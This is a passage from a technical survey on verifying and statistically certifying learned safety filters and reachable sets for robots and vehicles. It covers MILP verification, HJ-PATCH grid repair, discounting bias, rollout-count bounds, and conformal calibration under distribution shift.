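Their networks use ReLU units, each of which outputs either its input or zero. For any fixed set of active units, the network is linear. A mixed-integer linear program can therefore search the combinations of active units for a state that breaks either statement, or prove that there is none. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units, and each search returns only one counterexample. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with a gradient-based search, which takes less computation and finds counterexamples in batches, and call the exact solver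 only when that search finds none. They also add a penalty during training that encourages neighboring states to activate the same units, which leaves fewer combinations to check.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes until it is empty. To counteract this, the method looks for states just outside the set that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step, and trains the network to include them.

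The procedure produced a verified network for each of the nine tasks in the team's benchmark, Cersyve-9. The times below exclude the initial training, and the fifth column gives the share of sampled safe states that the verified set contains.

| Task | State variables | Training on counterexamples | Final proof | Safe states included | Parts replaced by a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% | none |
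| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 4 s | 96% | dynamics |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% | dynamics and margin |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1 s | 75% | none |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 3 s | 91% | dynamics |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% | dynamics |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% | dynamics and margin |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% | dynamics and margin |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 6 s | 40% | margin |

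As the last column shows, the team trained networks to imitate the dynamics, the margin function or both for seven of the tasks, because the solver can handle only piecewise linear functions. The proofs for those tasks hold for the imitations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with real robots and leave exact verification for later work. Extending the proofs to the original equations would require a bound on the imitation error, the same kind of bound the quadrotor with learned dynamics needed.

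The robot-dog task shows why verification is still worthwhile. An earlier team had used an unverified value network as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a state that this network classified as safe, but the simulated robot violated the constraint when it started there. Their own network classified the state as unsafe, and its safe set was not much smaller.

### Repairing the boundary on a grid

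Since a filter depends mainly on the boundary of the safe set, an engineer can keep most of a learned function and recompute only the part near the boundary. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm called HJ-PATCH. The algorithm copies the learned values onto a grid and marks the cells near the boundary, where the value is close to zero. At each marked cell, it checks whether some action can keep the value from falling. If none can, it lowers the value and marks the neighboring cells near the boundary for the next round. It stops when no marked cells remain.

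If the algorithm converges, it returns the largest part of the original safe set in which a controller can keep the system forever. Tonkens and colleagues prove this for the grid points. The proof extends to the states between them only with a fine enough grid, or with an extra disturbance scaled to the grid spacing and a Lipschitz constant.

The method's test case was one car following another, modeled with two state variables. The starting value function was the distance to the failure set, which ignores the limits on braking. With this function as the filter, 14 of 100 deliberately dangerous runs failed. After patching, none failed, and the patching needed 2% of the updates that a full grid computation would have used.

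Tonkens and colleagues patched learned barrier functions for two quadrotor models. Barrier functions are close relatives of value functions that also limit how fast a system may approach the boundary. Each test used 1,000 runs with an unsafe nominal policy. With four state variables, patching reduced the share of unsafe runs from 66.1% to 4.4% and took about a fourteenth as many updates as the full computation, which reached 2.0%. With six, patching reduced the share from 57.3% to 0.7% with a hundredth as many updates, while the full computation reached only 16.2%. Both grids were too coarse for the guarantee to apply, so these results don't certify safety. The paper doesn't report computing time in hours. The grid still has to cover the state space, and Tonkens and colleagues expect the savings to extend grid methods by only one or two dimensions.

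### How discounting makes doomed states look safe

In the double-integrator task, Yang and colleagues started from a network whose safe set was larger than the true one, partly because of approximation error and partly because of the training equation, which would have produced too large a set even with a perfect network.

They had trained it on the discounted fixed-point equation. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, introduced a discounted formulation that lets reinforcement learning compute safe sets even without a model of the dynamics. Methods of this kind handle much larger systems than grids can: Ganai and colleagues list one with a 112-dimensional state based on lidar readings. Researchers also use discounted values inside learned world models. In shorter notation, the discounted equation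 is

V = (1 − γ) l + γ min{ l, max V′ }

where V′ is the value at the next state and the maximum is over actions.

Take a state from which failure is unavoidable but still k steps away. The margin is 1 until then and −1 forever afterwards. Once the system has failed, both l and V′ are −1, so V is −1. One step earlier, l is 1 and V′ is lower, which gives

V = (1 − γ) + γ V′, or equivalently 1 − V = γ (1 − V′)

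The gap between V and 1 is 2 at the moment of failure, and each step further back multiplies it by γ. Therefore

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

This is positive when γᵏ is below one half. With γ = 0.99, that happens when failure is 69 or more steps away. The exact equation gives −1 at every distance.

A filter using the discounted value would let the system enter this region, where failure is unavoidable, because the value would turn negative only 68 steps before the failure. With γ = 0.9, which Yang and colleagues used for initial training, the value is wrongly positive when an unavoidable failure is 7 or more steps away. With γ = 0.9995, which Wang and colleagues chose for their race car, the error begins at 1,386 steps.

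The optimism also depends on how severe the failure is. If the margin is m before the failure and −c after it, the same calculation gives

V = m − (m + c) γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, m = 1 and c = 0.1, the value is positive only 10 steps before the failure. Shallow violations after long safe stretches are therefore the hardest to detect. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but this removes the bias only in the limit.

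### A discount that preserves the sign

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, place the discount elsewhere. They study reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without failing on the way. Let r be a function of the state that is positive only inside the target. Li and colleagues multiply each r and l by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps from the start, and obtain

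V = min{ l, max{ r, γ max V′ } }

For any γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a number by γᵗ doesn't change its sign, so V is positive exactly when the system can reach the target safely. The equation still has a single solution, and γ doesn't need to approach 1.

Suppose the doomed system above also never reaches its target, and r is −1 throughout. If failure is k steps away, the system's value is −γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and k = 69, this is about −0.5, whereas the older safety equation gives a number just above zero.

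The method doesn't transfer directly to problems with no target. The corresponding equation would be V = min{ l, γ max V′ }, and a system that stays at a margin of 1 forever would have a value of 0, since V = γV has no other solution. The value would then be the same for permanent safety as for the edge of failure. The bias of the older discounting also depends on the problem. In reach-avoid tasks it is cautious, because extra weight on the present lowers the value of a system that hasn't yet reached its target.

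A small γ also causes a practical problem. With γ = 0.95, a run that reaches its target after 100 steps has a value of at most 0.006 times the margin, so a tiny network error can reverse the sign. Li and colleagues also point out that this kind of training often settles on a poor solution even when the loss is close to zero. They therefore certify the learned policy's actions directly instead of relying on the learned value as proof.

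To certify a starting state, the computer simulates the policy for a fixed number of steps without disturbance and records its actions. It then bounds how far the real system could stray from this path if it took the same actions. If the starting state is uncertain by ε_x and each disturbance is at most ε_d, the distance after t steps is at most

Δₜ = Lᵗ ε_x + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) L_d ε_d

where L and L_d limit how strongly the next state depends on the present state and on the disturbance. The computer subtracts the largest change in l and r that this distance allows. If l stays positive and r becomes positive, every state within ε_x of the start can reach the target safely. The proof is deterministic and holds even if the value network is wrong. But the actions are fixed in advance, so the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon, like the open-loop bound for learned dynamics. A second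 version replaces the distance bound with a series of optimization problems and can certify more states.

Both versions ran about 10 checks per second on a 12-variable drone race with a 15-step horizon and a simulated 10-variable highway overtaking task with a 30-step horizon. Starting from states that the value network classified as safe, the drone succeeded in 88.9% of simulated runs and the car in 99.2%. Both succeeded every time when they started from certified states.

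The team then flew two small drones from 50 certified starting states, and the controlled drone overtook the other from all of them. These results exclude a few crashes that the team attributed to low batteries and motion-capture failures. The certificate covers neither problem because it assumes that the drone can produce the modelled acceleration and that the controller knows the starting state to within ε_x.

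## Three cars and a rocket: statistical checks of neural reachable sets

Proofs that cover every state take a lot of computation even for small systems, and a certificate for a single starting state covers only the states close to it. Lin and Bansal use a statistical check instead. They run a trained network's fallback policy from a large random sample of the states that the network classifies as safe, and use the number of failures to bound the unsafe share of the whole set. This is weaker than a proof because it allows a small part of the set to be unsafe. But the number of rollouts needed depends on how small that part has to be and how many rollouts fail, so a system with nine state variables doesn't inherently need more rollouts than a system with two.

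### Counting failures

Lin and Bansal's main test has three cars driving in a plane, with nine state variables in total. The cars move at a constant speed and can only steer, and the system fails if any two come too close. Bansal and Tomlin's nine-variable problem had a pursuer, but here a single policy steers all three cars to avoid a collision. Lin and Bansal trained a DeepReach network on this system and checked it in four steps.

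1. Choose a level δ. The candidate safe set contains every state where the network's value is above δ.
2. Draw N states independently from this set, by sampling the whole region and rejecting states whose value is too low.
3. Simulate the fallback policy from each state to the end of the horizon and record the lowest margin.
4. Count the failures k, the rollouts whose lowest margin was zero or negative.

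Let p be the unknown share of the set from which the policy fails. The probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N rollouts is

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of N. This sum, called a binomial tail, falls as p rises. Lin and Bansal find the share ε at which it equals a very small number β. If p were larger than ε, so few failures would have had a probability below β. They can therefore state, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a share ε of the set is unsafe.

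Without any failures, the condition is simply (1 − ε)ᴺ = β, which gives

N ≈ ln(1/β) / ε

Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so ln(1/β) is 36.84. Certifying ε = 10⁻⁵, or 99.999% safety, then takes 3,684,118 rollouts, and certifying ε = 10⁻⁴ takes about 368,000. The extreme confidence increases the number of rollouts relatively little, because that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. With β at 10⁻³, certifying ε = 10⁻⁵ would still take about 691,000 rollouts.

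A few failures weaken the guarantee only slightly. One failure in the 3.68 million rollouts raises ε from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For a larger candidate set, Lin and Bansal counted 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts, a rate of 0.0198%. The bound at β = 10⁻¹⁶ is about 0.0265%. Ten times as many rollouts with the same failure rate would lower the bound to about 0.0218%. More simulation brings the bound closer to the true failure rate, but reducing that rate requires a better network or policy.

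As in Yang and colleagues' proofs, a state counts as safe only if the fallback policy can keep the system safe starting from that state, regardless of whether a better controller could.

An engineer tries several levels δ to find the largest set that meets a target. Each try adds a chance of drawing a misleading sample, but β is so small that the probability of any bound being wrong over 1,000 tries is at most 10⁻¹³.

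### Split conformal prediction and scenario optimization

Lin and Bansal derive the bound twice, once with conformal prediction, which is popular in machine learning, and once with scenario optimization, which comes from control theory.

The braking car gives the simplest example of conformal prediction. An engineer trains a network on one set of brake tests to predict the stopping distance, then runs 99 new tests and records how far the car went beyond the predicted distance in each. This error is the test's nonconformity score, a measure of how badly a case fits the prediction. The method is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into training and calibration sets. The split is needed because errors on the training data would be misleadingly small.

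Suppose the car makes one more stop under the same conditions. The prediction error for this stop is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it exceeds the largest calibration error with probability 1/100 and the fifth largest with probability 5/100. If the engineer adds the fifth-largest calibration error to the predicted distance, the car will stop within the total with probability 95%. This probability is the same for any network, but a worse network has larger errors, so the engineer has to add a longer distance.

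The ranking argument works only if the 100 errors are exchangeable, which *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) defines as having a joint distribution that does not change when the cases are reordered. Independent tests on the same road meet this condition, but it fails if the road gets steadily wetter, because the last error is then likely to be among the largest.

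The 95% is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer could have drawn. In an unusually good run of 99 tests, the fifth-largest error is too small, and later stops will exceed it more than 5% of the time. If the engineer discards the k largest of N scores and uses the largest remaining one as the threshold, more than a share ε of future cases will exceed it only if at most k of the N scores came from the worst ε of all cases. Each score has probability ε of being one of those worst cases, so the chance of this is the same binomial tail as before, with p = ε. For the 99 brake tests, k is 4, and the chance that more than 10% of later stops will exceed the threshold is about 2.5%. In Calafiore's notation, the share of future cases above the threshold has a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution, whose mean is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

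Scenario optimization seeks the best design that satisfies a constraint in nearly all situations. An engineer draws N random situations, called scenarios, and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint in all but k discarded scenarios. The theory bounds the probability that this design will violate the constraint in a new scenario.

In this case the design is a single number, the lowest threshold that only the k discarded scores exceed, which is the same threshold as in conformal prediction. Calafiore derives the average violation rate by adding a new scenario to the N sampled ones and solving the problem again. If the new scenario is not discarded and does not set the threshold, the original threshold already covered it. Only k + 1 of the N + 1 scenarios can be discarded or set the threshold, and the new one is as likely as any other to be among them, so the rate is (k + 1)/(N +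 1).

For the reachable set, Lin and Bansal score each rollout by the negative of its lowest margin and discard the k failures, which makes the threshold the score of the worst successful rollout. Any new rollout that scores at or below this threshold also succeeds, so both theories give the bound that follows from counting failures.

Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction in general reduces to a scenario problem with one variable. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, connect the two theories in both directions. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports that the two methods give identical sets with parallel guarantees for reachable sets estimated from recorded trajectories, so choosing one over the other adds no safety for this kind of check.

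The theories are more useful when the same data are used both to shape the set and to certify it. If the design has d adjustable numbers instead of one, up to d scenarios can determine the solution, and the bound on the average violation rate for convex problems rises to (k + d)/(N + 1). Lin and Bansal avoid this increase because they draw the samples after the network is trained. Testing a finished set on fresh data is called the holdout method, and *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) shows that it can need significantly fewer samples to find a tight set. It works best when simulating rollouts takes little compute.

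They also need fewer rollouts because they score each one only once, at its worst moment. Other methods calibrate a separate error bound for each time step. Calafiore's rule combines such bounds by adding up their allowed violation rates and adding up the chances that each bound is wrong. With 50 steps and a total allowance of 10⁻⁴, each step is allowed only 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the same overall confidence and with no failures, this would take about 20 million rollouts instead of 368,000.

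### How much of the state space passes

In an earlier paper, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), Lin and Bansal tolerated no failures. They looked for the highest value that the network assigned to any state from which its policy failed, and kept only the states above that value. A single outlier could therefore rule out much of the state space.

For the three cars, this method certified a set covering 56% of the state space at 99.999% safety. Tolerating failures expanded the set to 81% of the state space but lowered the certified safety to 99.974%. If the samples were spread evenly, about 1 in 5,000 rollouts from the larger set failed, but nearly all of the failures came from the newly added part, where the rate was about 1 in 1,600.

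A poor network shrinks the certified set but does not invalidate the certificate. The check uses the network's values only to choose the candidate set, then counts failures in the rollouts. If the network gives high values to states that fail, k rises, and the engineer has to accept a larger ε or a smaller set. CARe's certificate also holds for a badly trained network, but proving it took hours for a system with only two state variables.

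The extreme case was a simulated rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing zone without entering the no-go zones beside it or dropping below it. Lin and Bansal could not certify any set at a target of 99.99% safety, because too many rollouts failed even among the states with the highest values.

They then simulated the existing policy from many states, recorded the lowest margin in each rollout (or the corresponding measure of success for the rocket), and retrained the network to predict it. They weighted cautious errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones, since optimistic errors cause the failures in the check. The policy stayed the same, so retraining changed only which states the network classified as safe. The table gives the certified volumes at 99.99% safety.

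| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The rocket's original policy could already land from nearly all of the states in the recovered 0.19, but the original network had ranked too many failing states above or among them. Without no-go zones, most of the gain came from starting states whose paths left the network's training region. The network's values there were wrong but still ranked the states in roughly the right order. The policy worked well anyway because it depends on the direction in which the value rises.

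Other researchers try to improve the network before checking it. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) guides DeepReach's training with approximate values from a planner that samples possible action sequences, then verifies the trained network with conformal prediction.

### What the probability refers to

The 99.974% is a share of starting states, not a sign that the cars have a 0.026% chance of colliding from each state. The simulation has no randomness, so the policy either always fails from a given state or never does. The failing states may also lie close together. When Lin and Bansal retrained the three-car network, the boundary of the safe set changed most where the third car was between the other two. They suggest that safety is harder to model there.

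The share depends on how the engineer samples the states. Uniform sampling gives equal weight to equal volumes of the state space, but cars in real traffic reach some regions more often than others. States in which cars approach one another at a crossroads fill a small part of the nine-dimensional space but may account for many real encounters. The engineer can sample from a different distribution, and the bound then holds for that distribution, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the states that a nominal policy steers into before a filter intervenes.

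As in training, random sampling can miss a very small unsafe region. The certificate would still be correct, because it allows an unsafe share of up to 10⁻⁵, but a car that started in that region would crash.

β is the probability that the engineer drew such an unrepresentative sample that the bound itself is false. At 10⁻¹⁶, this risk is much smaller than the risk of a mistake in the simulator. The rollouts use the modelled dynamics, so if the real brakes or steering are weaker, the count describes the wrong system. The rollouts also end at the horizon and assume that the fallback policy is in control from the start.

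Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. These are hard to sample because each rollout uses one particular disturbance, such as one pattern of wind, and a drone that survives one pattern may not survive the worst one. An engineer can draw the wind at random along with the starting state, but the resulting bound is only an average over winds.

### Checking smaller regions during a drone race

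A single threshold for the whole state space has to be strict enough for the regions where the network is least accurate, so it also excludes safe states elsewhere. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, add local checks to recover some of these states. They use Li and colleagues' 12-variable drone race, in which the controlled drone has to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate before it does.

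The controlled drone must also avoid the air that the opponent pushes down. At equal height, it must stay about 0.45 m away horizontally. If the opponent is 2 m higher, this minimum distance grows to about 0.77 m.

Before the race, the computer uses scenario optimization to find a coarse and deliberately cautious set of states from which the drone can reach its target safely. During the race, there are three possibilities:

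- If the drone's state is in this global set, the global certificate applies.
- If the state is outside the global set but inside a region that a local check has certified, the local certificate applies.
- If the state is in neither, there is no guarantee. The drone then uses a planner that simulates many random action sequences and favors the best ones. The learned policy supplies the starting point for this search, which tries to bring the drone back into a certified set.

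The rocket's certificates are much weaker than those for the three cars. Smith and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and β to 0.001 for both checks, and used 158 samples for each. They chose such a large ε to limit the computation and to avoid excluding too many states. By the binomial formula, 66 rollouts without a failure would be enough to certify a fixed set at these settings, so ε is this large partly because the formulas they used are conservative. But even with the binomial formula, 158 rollouts without a failure would only support an ε of about 0.04.

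Lin and Bansal bound the fraction of the certified set that is unsafe, whereas Smith and colleagues' global certificate bounds the probability that a sampled state is both unsafe and classified as safe. If the certified set filled only a fifth of the sampled region, an ε of 0.1 would allow half of that set to be unsafe.

In simulation, the team ran each controller from 500 starting states and counted a run as a success if the drone reached the gate safely before its opponent. The combined method had a higher success rate than three alternatives: the planner with a barrier-function filter, the planner with penalties for unsafe states, and a reinforcement-learning policy with a barrier-function filter. Smith and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart and do not give percentages.

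A second comparison tested the parts of the method separately. The full method succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, the planner alone, the planner with the learned policy as its starting point, and a version that kept the switching but replaced the learned policy with the planner. One weakness of the learned policy was that its training rewarded the drone for reaching the target set, where it was ahead of the opponent, faster and in line with the gate, but did not require it to stay there until it had passed through.

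These success rates are empirical results for the whole controller, while the certificates cover only its parts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet certified the full adaptive procedure, and that their bounds do not cover the distribution of states the drone meets in flight. That distribution depends on the controller's decisions, because each switch changes where the drone goes next and therefore which region the computer checks. The risk of a wrong certificate also grows with the number of certificates used. If a flight used 100 local certificates, each with β = 0.001, the probability that at least one was wrong could be as high as 10%.

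## A highway overtaking test: calibrated filters under distribution shift

Lin and Bansal certified that 99.974% of a set of states for the three cars is safe, but a filter takes over only in states that the nominal policy reaches. If the takeover states make up 0.1% of the set and include all the unsafe ones, the fallback policy could fail from 26% of them, and the certificate would still be correct.

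An engineer can instead calibrate the filter on states that the system visits in operation. But calibrating the filter affects when it intervenes, and therefore which states the system visits. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) encountered this problem in a simulated highway test in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*.

### Correcting the switching threshold

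The test used Li and colleagues' ten-variable overtaking task, in which a car has to pass the vehicle ahead while avoiding an oncoming one. The road is 2 units wide, and a run is unsafe if the car leaves the road or comes within 0.5 units of another vehicle. The nominal policy drives down the middle of the road at a steady speed and ignores the other vehicles.

Tabbara and colleagues trained five value functions with the discounted equation, each with its own fallback policy. The five differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then calibrated each value function as follows.

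1. Drive the car many times with an ordinary filter, which switches to the fallback policy when the next state's value is zero or negative.
2. Pick one state at random from each of 10,000 runs.
3. Simulate the fallback policy from each of these states and calculate the value it achieves.
4. Record how far the network's value exceeds the achieved value, counting underestimates as zero.
5. Sort these errors and take the 9,401st smallest as the correction q.

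This is split conformal prediction with an allowed error rate α of 0.06. For a new state from the same distribution, the network overestimates the achieved value by more than q with a probability of at most 6%. The corrected filter therefore allows the nominal action only if

V(next state) − q > 0

Earlier filters of this kind used a margin that the engineer picked by hand.

The 94% applies to one state at a time, and a run involves up to 200 decisions, so the figure is not the share of runs that are safe. The achieved value is also discounted, so it can be positive even for a run that ends in a collision.

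The team tested each filter in 50 runs. The nominal policy alone violated safety in 23 of 50, or 46%.

| Network | Correction q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 (2%) |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 (4%) |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 (6%) |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 (8%) |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 (22%) |

Every filter improved on the nominal policy, but the one with the largest correction, which should have been the most cautious, did worst.

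### Why the most cautious filter failed most often

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best and worst networks. The worst network had 11 violations in 50 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 36% for its true violation rate. The best had 1 in 50, and its interval ends at about 11%. The differences among the other four networks could easily be due to chance.

Tabbara and colleagues blame the early switching. The fallback policies were trained on runs in which the filter switched at a value of zero, so they had learned mostly from states where the car was about to enter the unsafe set. The margin function is ten times the distance to the nearest danger and reaches at most 10, in the middle of an empty road. A correction of 2.37 is almost a quarter of that maximum. Network 2's filter therefore took over while the car was still far from the other vehicles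 and the road's edges, in states where its fallback policy had little training and could act unpredictably.

The table also fits a simpler explanation. The correction measures how much a network overestimates its own fallback policy, so a large correction may just mean that the network is poor. Changing α for the same network is a better test, because a smaller α gives a larger correction and should make the filter safer. Violations did not fall steadily as α decreased, which points to distribution shift, but the team acknowledges that 50 runs per setting may be too few to show a trend.

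The calibration did not cover the filter that the team deployed, whatever went wrong with network 2. With 10,000 states, the actual coverage is almost certainly within a percentage point of 94%, but only for states that the car visits when the filter switches at zero. Subtracting q changes the filter, so the car visits different states and the new filter needs its own calibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly argues that, for filters built from barrier functions, a calibrated threshold is valid only for the policy that generated the data.

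A quadcopter experiment shows the effect more clearly. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) started with a simulated policy that had no information about four obstacles in a room and hit one in 52% of flights. They used 25 recorded collisions to build a region of suspect states that would contain at least 90% of the policy's future collisions. They then used the region in two ways, with 50 flights each.

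The policy constrained to stay out of the region still crashed in 32% of flights. The region described where the original policy crashed, but the constrained policy crashed elsewhere, mostly at the corners of the obstacles. In the other version, the original policy flew unchanged until its plan entered the region, and a backup policy then steered towards a recorded safe flight. This reduced the crash rate to 14%. The calibration holds in this version until the first alert, because the policy is unchanged before then, but it doesn't cover what the backup policy does afterwards.

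### Certifying the final policy

Tabbara and colleagues deal with the shift in a second stage. They fix the complete policy, including the correction and the switching rule, and run it from N new starting states drawn from the distribution expected in use. The guarantee comes from counting failures, as with Lin and Bansal's rollouts. If k runs fail, the probability of a safe run has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution.

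One candidate for this stage was an ensemble of all five networks. It allows the nominal action if any of the five corrected values is positive. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy of the network with the highest corrected value. The better version of the ensemble, which chooses again at every step, failed in 2 of 50 runs, even though it included network 2. But choosing the highest of five values favors overestimates. Each corrected value may be too high for 6% of states, so the highest could be too high for as many as 30%. The first-stage guarantee therefore does not carry over to the ensemble, and only a test of the whole policy can certify it.

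Two failures in 50 fresh runs would give a Beta(48, 3) distribution with a mean of 94.1% and a fifth percentile of 87.9%, so an engineer could state with 95% confidence that at least 87.9% of runs are safe. At the confidence Lin and Bansal demanded, 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, the same result would show only that at least about 41% of runs are safe. Certifying 99% safety with 95% confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. If the engineer has tried several values of α and kept the one that did best, certifying it requires new runs that were not used to choose it.

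This certificate covers one policy on one distribution. The simulation draws starting positions and speeds from fixed ranges, and the other vehicles never react to the car. A different nominal policy or a busier road would require new runs, whereas an exact value function protects any nominal policy. The calculation also doesn't use the value function, so any controller with the same record would receive the same certificate, including one designed without reachability analysis.

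### How much coverage a shift can remove

Sometimes an engineer cannot run new tests but can limit how much the conditions have changed. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a bound holds with probability 1 − α under the calibration distribution, then in use

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains. A 99.99% guarantee with a 1% shift becomes a 98.99% guarantee. The permitted failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, about a hundredfold, because all of the shifted probability could land on failures.

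*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound, which also covers calibration cases that depend on one another or come from different distributions. When the cases are independent, the bound allows a loss of up to 2d − d², which would reduce 99.99% to 98.00%.

In the quadcopter experiment, the shift was too large for either bound to be useful. The suspect region contained at least 90% of the original policy's collisions and, by design, none of the constrained policy's. The distance between the two collision distributions was therefore at least 0.9, and subtracting it from the 90% coverage gives a lower bound of at most zero.

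Smaller shifts can cause far fewer missed collisions than the bound allows. Feldman and colleagues varied how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room. When their data came from only one side, the warning system missed more collisions as starts on the other side became more common, and the miss rate came close to the bound. When at least a quarter of the data came from each side, the miss rate stayed close to the 5% target for every mix they tested.

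The main practical difficulty is finding d, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities. One alternative is to compare only the scores, since a conformal threshold only separates high scores from low ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest change, over all thresholds, in the share of scores below the threshold. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.01, ..., 0.99, and every score in deployment is 0.001 higher. The two sets have no value in common, so their total variation distance is 1, but the share below any threshold changes by at most 1%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives coverage bounds from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and gives an example in which they support a 90% guarantee while the total variation bound supports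 none. The engineer still needs scores from the new conditions to measure this distance.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If an engineer knows how the distribution has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration state s gets the weight

w(s) = (probability density of s in use) / (probability density of s in calibration)

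so a state that is three times as common in use counts three times. If e_i is the error at calibration state s_i, the correction is the smallest q for which

sum of w(s_i) over states with e_i ≤ q ≥ (1 − α) × (sum of all w(s_i) + w(s_new))

The last term is the weight of the new state, whose error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary correction.

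The method allows the frequency of states to change but requires that what happens from each state stay the same. The highway filter meets this condition because a given state leads to the same achieved value however the car got there. But the weights depend on two unknown densities in ten dimensions, and one of them changes whenever q changes. Reweighting also relies on the usual assumption, stated in *KMM-CP* (2026), that the states met in use have a positive probability in calibration. If a larger correction takes the car into states that no calibration run could reach, no weighting of the existing runs will show how the fallback policy behaves there.

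Even when the weights are known, a small shift can greatly reduce the effective size of the calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a few states are about 21 times as common in use as in calibration, while the ratio elsewhere is about 0.99. Only about 1% of the total probability has moved, but a bound that scales with the largest ratio divides the effective size by 21. The highway filter's 10,000 states would then count as about 476.

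Barber and colleagues avoid density ratios by fixing the weights in advance. If conditions drift over time, each case's weight can be ρ raised to the power of its age, with ρ slightly below 1. The loss of coverage is small if recent cases resemble the next one. With ρ = 0.99, however, all past cases have a total weight of at most 99, compared with 1 for the new case. The lowest error rate they can support is therefore 1%, however long the record, so this weighting could not maintain a 99.99% guarantee.

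### Allowing for a limited change of policy

Another repair bounds the effect of a policy change directly. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a car near a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car keeps a minimum separation from the pedestrian's predicted path, plus a radius r to allow for prediction errors. If the car drives differently, the pedestrian walks differently, so r can no longer be set from errors measured under the old policy.

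The team runs the current policy many times and computes the conformal bound q on the prediction error. For the next policy, they use

new r = q + K × (size of the policy change)

The size of the change is the largest difference between the old and new actions at any step. K is the limit on how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change. It comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian.

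The new radius depends on the new policy, which in turn depends on the new radius. To resolve this, suppose that changing the radius by one metre moves the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres, with κ below 1. If the old radius was 2 m, q is 1 m and κ is 0.5, the new radius has to satisfy

r = 1 + 0.5 × (2 − r)

which gives r = 1.33 m. The car can then collect new data and shrink the radius again.

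In the simulated pedestrian test, the target was for 90% of paths to stay within the radius. With the added term, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When the team recalibrated after each change but left out the term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. A second test, with quadcopters, was less informative because every method avoided all collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the changes.

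Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' guarantee requires a valid K, which can be large over long horizons for the same reason as the open-loop error bound for learned dynamics. The method also suits switching filters poorly, because a slightly higher threshold can replace the nominal action with a very different fallback action. The two policies then differ by up to the full range of the controls, and the added term may leave no room to drive.

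### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). At each step t, the method predicts a bound, observes whether the outcome exceeded it, and updates the error rate used for the next bound:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ (α − err_t)

Here α is the target rate, λ is a step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t gives a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and a correct bound raises it by 0.01. Four correct bounds therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate at one in five.

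If α_t starts at the target, the share of misses after T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

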